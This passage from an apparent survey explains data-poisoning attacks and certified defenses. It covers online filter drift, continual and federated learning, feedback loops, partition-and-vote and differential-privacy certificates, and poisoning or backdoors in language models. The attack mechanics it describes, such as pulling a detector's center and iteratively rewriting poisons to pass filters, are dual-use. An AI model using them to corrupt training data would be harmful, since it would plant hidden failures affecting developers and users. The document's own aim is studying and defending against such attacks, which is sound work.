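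The second has 10,000 features, and each clean example involves only one of them. After a clean example corrects a parameter, it takes about 10,000 more clean examples on average before one corrects that parameter again, while a single poisoned example can push all the parameters the wrong way. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

The pattern was similar on real data when 10% of the stream was poison. The attacks did the least damage on a breast cancer dataset with nine features and the most on a film review dataset with 100 features. With weak defenses, the film review model made more errors than there were poisoned points. The slab filter worked best overall.

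Very strict filters backfired because they also rejected clean examples and slowed learning. Error was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean data. Wang and colleagues did not run the control-based attacks in these tests. They thought existing fully online attacks needed too much computation for data with many features and long streams, or depended too much on knowing the future. Their attackers instead replanned from the current model whenever they could insert a poisoned example.

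### A filter that follows its own data

Suppose a filter accepts examples within a distance $r$ of its center, and after each batch it moves its center to that batch's average. The clean examples average 0. The attacker controls a share $e$ of every batch, sees the current center $c(t-1)$, and puts all the poisons at the edge of the filter, at $c(t-1)+r$. The next center is

$$c(t)=(1-e)\times 0+e\times\big(c(t-1)+r\big)=e\times\big(c(t-1)+r\big).$$

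With $e=3\%$ and $r=2$, the center moves to 0.06 after one batch, 0.0618 after two and 0.06185 after three. It settles where $c=e(c+r)$, which gives

$$c=\frac{er}{1-e}=\frac{0.06}{0.97}\approx 0.062.$$

This is also the limit for a single filter fitted to poisoned data. An attacker who sees every new center and responds to it gains only 3% over a single attempt, because the fresh clean data in each batch cancel 97% of the previous shift.

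Kloft and Laskov proved the same limit for a detector that updates after every request. Their detector raises an alarm when a web request is far from the average of recent requests. The attacker sends harmless-looking requests that pull the average toward a planned exploit until the exploit looks normal. If the detector's memory holds 1,000 requests and 3% of incoming requests are poisoned, the average takes about 700 incoming requests to move half the possible distance.

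#### Assumptions that change the answer

The result depends most on the attacker's share of the data. If $e$ is 100%, no clean data pull the center back, so it moves by 2 with every batch and never stops. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, an attacker with full control moves the center by one radius for every 1,000 poisons.

A detector that never discards old examples is much harder to move, because each new example counts for less than the last. If it starts from 1,000 clean examples, an attacker needs at least 19,000 poisoned examples instead of 3,000 to move its center three radii, and about 22 million instead of 10,000 to move it ten radii. However, the detector also adapts more and more slowly to real changes in the traffic.

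The example also assumes that the filter keeps accepting every clean example. As the center moves, some clean examples may fall outside the boundary, leaving fewer to pull the center back. Kloft and Laskov suggest monitoring the false-alarm rate, the share of clean examples that the filter rejects. If the rate gets too high, the defender stops training and restores an earlier model. With a maximum rate of 0.5%, the limit in the example rises only from 0.062 to about 0.072.

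Finally, the clean average might not stay at 0. If ordinary traffic also changes, the defender can't easily tell how much of the center's movement comes from poison.

Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on recorded web traffic and 20 kinds of exploit. They calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For an exploit with a calculated minimum of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Supplying that much traffic to a busy website would be expensive. An attacker who controlled all the new data needed a number of poisoned examples equal to at most 35% of the original training set.

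### Poisoning one task after another

Continual learning trains a model on a series of tasks, usually without keeping the old data. A common approach, regularization, penalizes changes to the parameters so that the model doesn't forget earlier tasks. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when this approach can still guarantee that the error falls toward its minimum as the number of tasks $T$ grows.

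They call attacks frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if it stays fixed. An attack is bounded if its size grows more slowly than $T$. It is shifted if it pushes the data in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if it adds noise that averages to zero.

| Frequency | Size | Type | Can regularization guarantee convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No |
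| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with a check between tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes |

Each "no" means that at least some learning problems have no guarantee, but attacks can still fail. Frequent shifted attacks are hard to defend against because the defender can't distinguish them from a real change in the tasks. A failure to converge can also be minor. Under a frequent shifted attack, for example, the re-centering filter never returns to 0 but never exceeds 0.062.

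When attacks are infrequent, an unusually large change in the parameters can mean either that the new task is poisoned or that it is clean and undoing the damage from an earlier attack. A defender who rejects every task that causes such a change may therefore reject the clean task that would repair the model. Hu and Duan combine the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the resulting score is too high, the defender discards both updates, because either task could be the poisoned one.

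For linear regression with poisoned labels, they prove that this keeps the error within a limit proportional to $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $T$ is the total number of tasks. Doubling $K$ quadruples the limit, and multiplying $T$ by ten cuts it to a tenth. An attack too small to trigger the check can't prevent convergence.

Hu and Duan also tested the check on two image datasets, each split into 100 tasks, 10 of them poisoned. The check detected every attack. On CIFAR-100, where they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model, so accuracy alone gave little sign of the attacks.

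The practical version of the check compares each score with a multiple of the recent average instead of the threshold in the proof. An attacker might be able to raise that average gradually before a larger attack, much like moving the center of a filter. The defender also has to store curvature matrices whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters, or use a less accurate approximation.

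iCaRL, a method that mixes saved clean examples from earlier tasks into each new task, helped only when attacks were infrequent. In that case it did better than plain regularization, but it did much worse when attacks were frequent.

### Federated learning

Federated learning gives an attacker unusually good feedback because the server sends the current model to the participating devices in every round. A malicious participant gets the exact parameters without querying the model or training a surrogate, and can estimate from the next model what its last attempt achieved.

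Instead of poisoning their data, participants can also skip training and send any update they like. Fang and colleagues showed in 2020 that such updates could defeat several methods designed to combine updates safely despite malicious participants. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed stronger attacks in 2021. Both teams commonly let the attacker control about a fifth of the participants, a large share for a service that runs on millions of phones.

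In 2022, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two colleagues examined more realistic conditions, in which attackers controlled far less than 1% of the participants. They found that even simple defenses, such as capping the size of each update, were usually enough.

An attacker with a small share of the phones also gets less feedback. Suppose the server picks 100 of a million phones for each round, and the attacker controls 1,000 phones. The attacker takes part in only about one round in ten, and clean updates undo some of the damage in between.

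Spreading an attack over time can still help an attacker avoid detection, as when Singh and colleagues' attacker made very small changes over 50 rounds. Zhao and colleagues list federated and continual learning among the areas where poisoning needs more research, and note that distributed training makes it hard to identify who is responsible.

### The cost of repeated rounds

An attacker can also revise the poison between complete training runs. The total cost is

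$$\text{rounds}\times(\text{crafting}+\text{testing}).$$

For ImageNet, gradient matching took just under 4 GPU-hours per attack, so crafting poisons for ten rounds would take about 40 GPU-hours. MetaPoison would need an estimated 500 GPU-days per attack, so ten rounds would take 5,000 GPU-days, or nearly 14 years on one GPU. Speeding up a single attack can therefore make repeated attacks feasible.

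With language models, testing poisons usually takes more computation than crafting them, as it did in Muhamed and colleagues' search for the best poison set. When the victim does the training, the attacker doesn't supply that computation, but may have to pay a fee and reveals every attempt to the victim. An attacker who tests on a copy of the model avoids the fee and the exposure, but the poisons may not work on the real model.

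Automation can also save the attacker time. For example, a language model could rewrite the poisoned examples after each failed attempt, until they passed the filter and still changed the victim's model.

### Why large models give poor feedback

Someone who plants documents for a large model's pretraining has to wait for the developer to collect the data, train the model and release it before seeing whether the attack worked. If releases come six months apart, ten attempts take five years, however little each one costs.

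An attacker also learns little from each release. They can query the finished model as often as they like, and distinguishing a success rate of 30% from one of 40% takes roughly 350 queries to each version. But all the queries to one version test a single training run, so the attacker can't tell from them whether the poison would work again with a different random order of the data.

A failed attack is even harder to interpret. The crawler may have missed the documents, a filter may have removed them, there may have been too few, or later safety training may have erased their effect. Each calls for a different correction. The developer has probably also changed the model and the rest of the data since the last release, so even if the next attack works better, the new poison may not be the reason. The attacker's problem is similar to that of Hu and Duan's defender, who sees a large change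 and can't tell which task caused it.

Feedback-driven attacks are more practical against systems that update often on data from users and let those users see the result. These can include spam filters, recommender systems and fine-tuning services, such as the interface Muhamed and colleagues used for Kimi-K2.5.

Defenders can make this feedback slower and less informative. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours and checking its effect on the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from it. A developer can also train on a random sample of what users submit and avoid telling them which examples the filter rejected. A fine-tuning service can limit the number of jobs per customer and look for long series of nearly identical datasets, which a search like Muhamed and colleagues' would produce.

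A spam filter that waits a day before learning misses that day's new spam, and job limits inconvenience honest customers who are testing their own data. These measures also do little against an attacker who designs the poison from published papers or tests it on a copy of the model.

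## Defenses that hold however the attacker adapts

For each prediction, a certified defense gives a number, called a certificate, which is the largest change to the training set for which it can prove the prediction stays the same. The proof covers every change up to that size, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker found the poisons.

The proof covers every possible set of poisons within the budget. Unlimited computing power, full knowledge of the defense and years of feedback therefore don't help an attacker, who can gain only by controlling more data.

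A certificate guarantees that a limited number of changes to the training data won't change a prediction, but not that the prediction is correct. The defender can use one even if the data is already poisoned. If the certificate covers ten changes and an attacker has added ten poisoned examples, removing them takes ten changes, so the model would have made the same prediction without the attack.

### Partition and vote

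Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. They assign each example to a part with a hash function, a fixed calculation on the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. An attacker who adds an image therefore can't move other images to different parts. They also sort the examples and fix the random seeds, so retraining a model on an unchanged part gives exactly the same model.

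Suppose 250 models classify a photograph, and 160 vote "parrot", 60 vote "dog" and 30 vote for other classes. Each added poison reaches only one model, and at worst it turns a "parrot" vote into a "dog" vote, which shrinks the 100-vote gap by two. After 49 poisons the count is 111 to 109, and "parrot" still wins. A fiftieth could produce a tie, so the prediction is certified against 49 or 50 poisons, depending on the tie-breaking rule. A better-designed poison can't do more damage, because the proof already assumes that each poison gives the attacker complete control of the model it reaches.

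Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the altered version to another. A certificate of 49 changes therefore covers only 24 altered images, which matters for clean-label attacks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

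#### What the defender gives up

The last column of the table shows how many added or removed examples the vote provably tolerates for at least half of the test images, counting only images it classifies correctly.

| Data and number of models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
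| CIFAR-10, 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs, 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 92% on CIFAR-10, so voting lowers accuracy by roughly 22 percentage points with 50 models and 36 with 250, although Levine and Feizi used a different network. The largest possible certificate is half the number of models, but adding models leaves each with less data. With 250 models, each learns from only about 200 images and they often disagree, so a vote as clear as 160 to 60 would be unusual.

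The certificates also cover far fewer changes than real attacks make. Gradient matching on CIFAR-10 typically alters 500 images, which counts as 1,000 changes, while the best result in the table covers nine. Voting might still stop the larger attack, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Training takes little computation because each model sees so few examples. The 250 CIFAR-10 models took about 2.4 GPU-hours in total to train, but the defender has to run all of them for every prediction.

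The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then learn a representation from the full set of images and each use only the labels in their own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 flipped labels for half of the test images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves partition and vote by using each example to train several models, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second vote between the two leading classes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to get a prediction right, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate a number of poisons roughly proportional to $N/n$. If this is true, partition and vote with the most data-efficient learner is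 already within a constant factor of the best possible defense. Defenders could then gain most by finding models that learn from fewer examples.

### Limiting the influence of one example

Differential privacy began as a way to stop a program's output from revealing much about any one person in its data. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. A randomized training procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any datasets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

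$$P\big(M(A)\in S\big)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P\big(M(B)\in S\big)+\delta.$$

To apply this to poisoning, let $S$ be all the models that label one particular black dog a parrot. Suppose clean training produces such a model 1% of the time, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is small enough to ignore. One poison can then raise the chance to at most 1.1%. Each further poison multiplies this limit by $e^{0.1}$, so ten poisons can raise the chance to at most 2.7%. With 50 poisons, the limit is 148 times the original 1%, which is over 100%, so it no longer restricts the attack.

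DP-SGD, the usual method for differentially private training, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the gradient of each batch. This also weakens the influence of clean examples, most of all the unusual ones that the model has only a few images to learn from.

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues tested differentially private training against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned. Pushing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and that result covers only one attack. A proof covering all 500 poisoned images would require much more noise, because $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.005 just to keep the factor by which those images can change the probability of any outcome under ten.

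*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from the same training method. It calculates the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\epsilon$, instead of relying on one pair, and treats each mix of added and removed examples separately. It also covers an attacker who poisons the training data and slightly alters the test image, if the defender adds noise to both training and test images or combines noisy test images with partition and vote. The experiments measure certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, not the success of real attacks, so they do not update the 2020 figure. The defender has to train many models to estimate the probabilities in the proof.

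The same paper found a mistake in an earlier certificate based on differential privacy. The certificate did not account for how the effects of several poisoned examples in one batch add up. A proof protects the defender only if it is correct and the training program meets the proof's assumptions.

DP-SGD and partition-and-vote both require the defender to change how training works. Sosnin and colleagues instead calculate limits on what an attacker can do to an existing training procedure. At each step, their method computes a range for every parameter that contains all the values an attacker could have produced. For example, if a batch has 100 examples and no gradient can exceed 1 in size, replacing one example can shift the average gradient by at most 0.02. At the next step, the gradients of the clean examples are also uncertain, because they depend on parameters that could lie anywhere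 in their ranges, so the ranges widen as training goes on. If every model within the final ranges makes the same prediction, the method certifies that prediction. It can fail to certify predictions that are safe, because the ranges include combinations of parameters that no attack could reach.

### Attackers who watch the model learn

A certificate that limits the harm from up to a fixed number of poisoned examples still holds if the attacker chooses them after watching the model, because the finished dataset contains no more than that number. But a model that learns from users indefinitely will eventually receive more poisoned examples than any fixed number. Bose and colleagues therefore prove a limit on the average harm over time when a given share of the data is poisoned.

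Their method uses a function $\lambda$ that gives every possible state of the model a score. If $\theta$ is the current state, $\theta'$ the next one, $z$ the poison and $\ell$ the harm, then for any choice of $\lambda$

$$\text{average harm}\ \le\ \max_{\theta,\,z}\Big(\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)\Big).$$

Once the model has settled into a stable pattern, its score rises as much as it falls, so the average change in the score is zero. Adding that change to the harm therefore leaves the average harm the same, so the average harm can't exceed the maximum of the harm plus the change in score.

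Watching the model may not help an attacker, as a simple case shows. A program estimates the average of a data stream by moving a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward each new example. The clean examples average 0, 3% of the examples are poison, and a filter rejects anything above 2. The harm is the estimate $\theta$ itself, and we choose the score $\lambda(\theta)=\theta/\eta$. If the attacker sends the value $z$, the expected change in the score is $0.03z-\theta$. Adding the harm cancels $\theta$ and leaves $0.03z$, which is at most 0.06. An attacker who always sends 2, without looking at the estimate, reaches this maximum.

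If the harm is the squared distance from the true average, as in Bose and colleagues' version, watching does help the attacker. The attacker can see which way random variation has moved the estimate and push it further that way, and the certificate accounts for this.

To find a low limit, Bose and colleagues search only quadratic functions $\lambda$, which makes the problem convex. They also use the certificate to choose training settings. For a linear classifier, they look for a learning rate and regularization level that keep both the ordinary loss and the certified harm low on related tasks. For example, they use four pairs of digits, including 4 and 9, to choose settings for a classifier that tells 1 from 7.

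They then attacked classifiers of digits, clothing and photographs using 1% to 5% poisoned data. The attacker could read the parameters at every step and either follow the gradient or flip a label. The measured harm always stayed below the certified limit. These attacks were fairly simple, so the worst case could lie anywhere between the measured harm and that limit.

Bose and colleagues also certified a small reward model, which scores how helpful a chatbot's answers are so that developers can train the chatbot on the scores. The model was linear and used fixed features from BERT. They can compute certificates only for averages and linear classifiers, and they leave deep networks to future work.

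### Counting months instead of poisons

An attacker who can post one document on the web can often post thousands. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore limits when poison can arrive instead of how much can arrive. It defines an attack's earliness as the time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data collection, and its duration as the time from the first poisoned sample to the last.

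One defense trains a new model each month, on that month's data alone or on the last few months, and takes a vote of the most recent models. Suppose 24 models, each trained on one month of headlines, classify a new headline, and 17 vote "politics", 4 vote "travel" and 3 vote for other categories. An attack that began within the last five months can reach at most five models, however many headlines it adds. At worst, all five switch from "politics" to "travel", and "politics" still wins 12 to 9. If each model trains on three months of data, a five-month attack can reach seven models, because the poison stays in the training data for longer.

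Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 *HuffPost* headlines in 41 categories, published between 2012 and 2017. A single model trained on the latest month was 54% accurate, and a vote of 24 such models was slightly less accurate. For a sizable share of headlines, the vote provably withstood attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6–9 months. The extra computation was small because the defender trained only one new model each month and all the models shared a feature extractor.

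This defense suits news because old headlines are of little use for training. Training on twelve months of headlines instead of one slightly lowered overall accuracy. But for headlines about college, it raised accuracy from 42% to 57%, and a defender who splits such data by month gives up that gain. The defense also fails against an attacker patient enough to plant poison for most of two years.

The proof assumes that attackers can't backdate their poisons. A publication date on someone else's website may not be reliable, because an attacker who takes over an old page can change its contents and keep the date. A developer can avoid this problem by using the date its own crawler first collected that exact text.

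### Does it help the attacker to see the data?

Many attacks assume that the attacker knows the victim's clean training data, so theorists have studied how much hiding the data helps as a defense. They call an attacker "adaptive" if the attacker sees the clean sample before corrupting it, and "oblivious" if the attacker must choose how to corrupt the source of the data before anyone draws the sample. Both attackers know the learning algorithm. This meaning of "adaptive" is narrower than reacting to a defense or to the victim's model.

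Blanc, Lange, Malik and Tan showed in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) that adaptive and oblivious attackers are equivalent when they can only add examples. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024), Blanc and Valiant extended this to attackers who add, remove or alter examples. If an algorithm works on $n$ examples despite an oblivious attacker, the defender can make it work almost as well against an adaptive one by collecting a larger set of $m$ examples and running the algorithm on $n$ of them picked at random.

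Random selection helps because the attacker can't tell which clean examples the algorithm will use, and so can't tailor the poisons to them. It doesn't lower the share of poison. The theorem holds only if the attacker doesn't know the random choice in advance and the clean examples are independent draws from one distribution. It also preserves only the robustness that the algorithm already had, so an algorithm that fails against an oblivious attacker will still fail.

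The price is in the amount of data:

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln d)^2}{\epsilon^4}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed difference between the two success probabilities, and $d$ is the number of things an attacker can do to one example, so $d=2$ for an attacker who can only keep or delete it. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about five quadrillion examples, not counting an unspecified constant. Nobody could collect that many, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing that the advantage of seeing the data has a limit.

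The formula may overstate how many more examples are needed against an adaptive attacker, but some increase is unavoidable. In a task Blanc and Valiant describe, estimating how many different values a source can produce takes roughly a thousand examples against an oblivious attacker and a million against an adaptive one, when both can only delete examples. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues proved in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) that if testing whether a normal distribution has a mean of zero takes about $n$ examples against an oblivious attacker, it takes at least about $n^{4/3}$ against an adaptive one, so 1,000 examples would become at least about 10,000. They also found strong evidence that this difference disappears for algorithms that run in a reasonable time.

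The size of $d$ matters too. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) constructs a problem, with infinitely many possible examples, that a program can solve against an oblivious attacker but not against an adaptive one, however much data it has. Digital data has only finitely many possible values, so the equivalence still applies, but it can require an enormous amount of data.

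### What the proofs cover in large language models

Partition and vote was designed for classifiers, which give one answer from a short list. A language model writes one token after another, and changing an early token changes what it is likely to write afterward. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) handle this by having the models vote on each token in turn.

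They also distinguish between changing an answer and producing a particular harmful one. Suppose 20 models vote on the next token, with 12 for "Sorry", 8 for "Unfortunately" and none for "Sure". Two poisons could bring "Unfortunately" level with "Sorry", but that would do little harm. The attacker would need at least seven to bring "Sure" level with the leader, because they must take votes from both of the other tokens.

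In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a billion-parameter language model to choose the right external tool for a task. They split 50,000 examples among 500 copies of the model. For the median test case, an attacker would have needed to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. But one answer took 150 seconds on a single GPU instead of 0.3. The defender could avoid the delay by running the copies on many GPUs at once.

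Certificates for free-form text were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 parts and trained one copy of a model on each part, using models with one to four billion parameters. With the run-off method, they could guarantee about the first eight tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, but only about one token against nine examples.

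Voting worked far beyond its proven guarantee. In one test, an existing attack that promotes chosen subjects, such as Tesla, poisoned 10% of the preference data. Its highest success rate fell from 49% with a single model to 6% with voting. An attack designed to mislead most of the copies at once might do better.

These certificates assume that the pretrained model is clean. Extending partition and vote to pretraining would mean training many much smaller models on the same data. To certify an answer against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a developer would need about 500 separately pretrained models that agreed almost unanimously. If 500 models shared the 260 billion tokens that trained the 13-billion-parameter model, each would get 520 million, enough for 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

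Differential privacy has reached pretraining, but only for small models. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a billion-parameter model that Google trained entirely with differential privacy, the largest open-weight model of its kind at the time. Its guarantee is meant to protect individual pieces of training data and weakens quickly as the number of poisoned documents grows. Even if $\epsilon$ were as low as 0.1, the guarantee would allow 250 poisoned documents to make an outcome up to $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, times more likely. Noise and capped gradients might still stop such an attack in practice, but developers would have to test that.

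None of these methods gives a useful guarantee for pretraining a trillion-parameter model. They are closer to practical for small fine-tuned models, particularly when the model chooses its answer from a list.

### Provenance and audits

Where no proof exists, developers can at least record where each document came from, when they collected it and who could have changed it. These provenance records help establish how much data an attacker might control, and every certificate depends on an assumption about that amount. If a model misbehaves, the records also let developers find related documents, remove them and retrain.

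Provenance can also strengthen a certificate. If the developer puts all documents from one website in the same part of the training data, a person who controls that site can poison only one model, however many documents they publish. The certificate then holds up to a certain number of poisoned websites instead of poisoned documents. An attacker could respond by setting up many sites, so the developer might group sites by owner or give less weight to new ones.

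A developer can also store a cryptographic fingerprint of each file and reject any later copy that doesn't match. This catches changes made after the first download, but not a file that was poisoned from the start or a contractor who writes bad examples under their own name.

Audits check the finished model for the effects of poisoning. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defenses that use the model's parameters and a small clean dataset to detect a poisoned model, recognize inputs that contain a trigger, or restore the model's normal behavior. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) finds that further training on trusted data does not always remove a backdoor.

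An audit can find only behavior that its tests bring out. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no harmful answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand such prompts would. But this result provides almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor triggered by a phrase that ordinary users never type.
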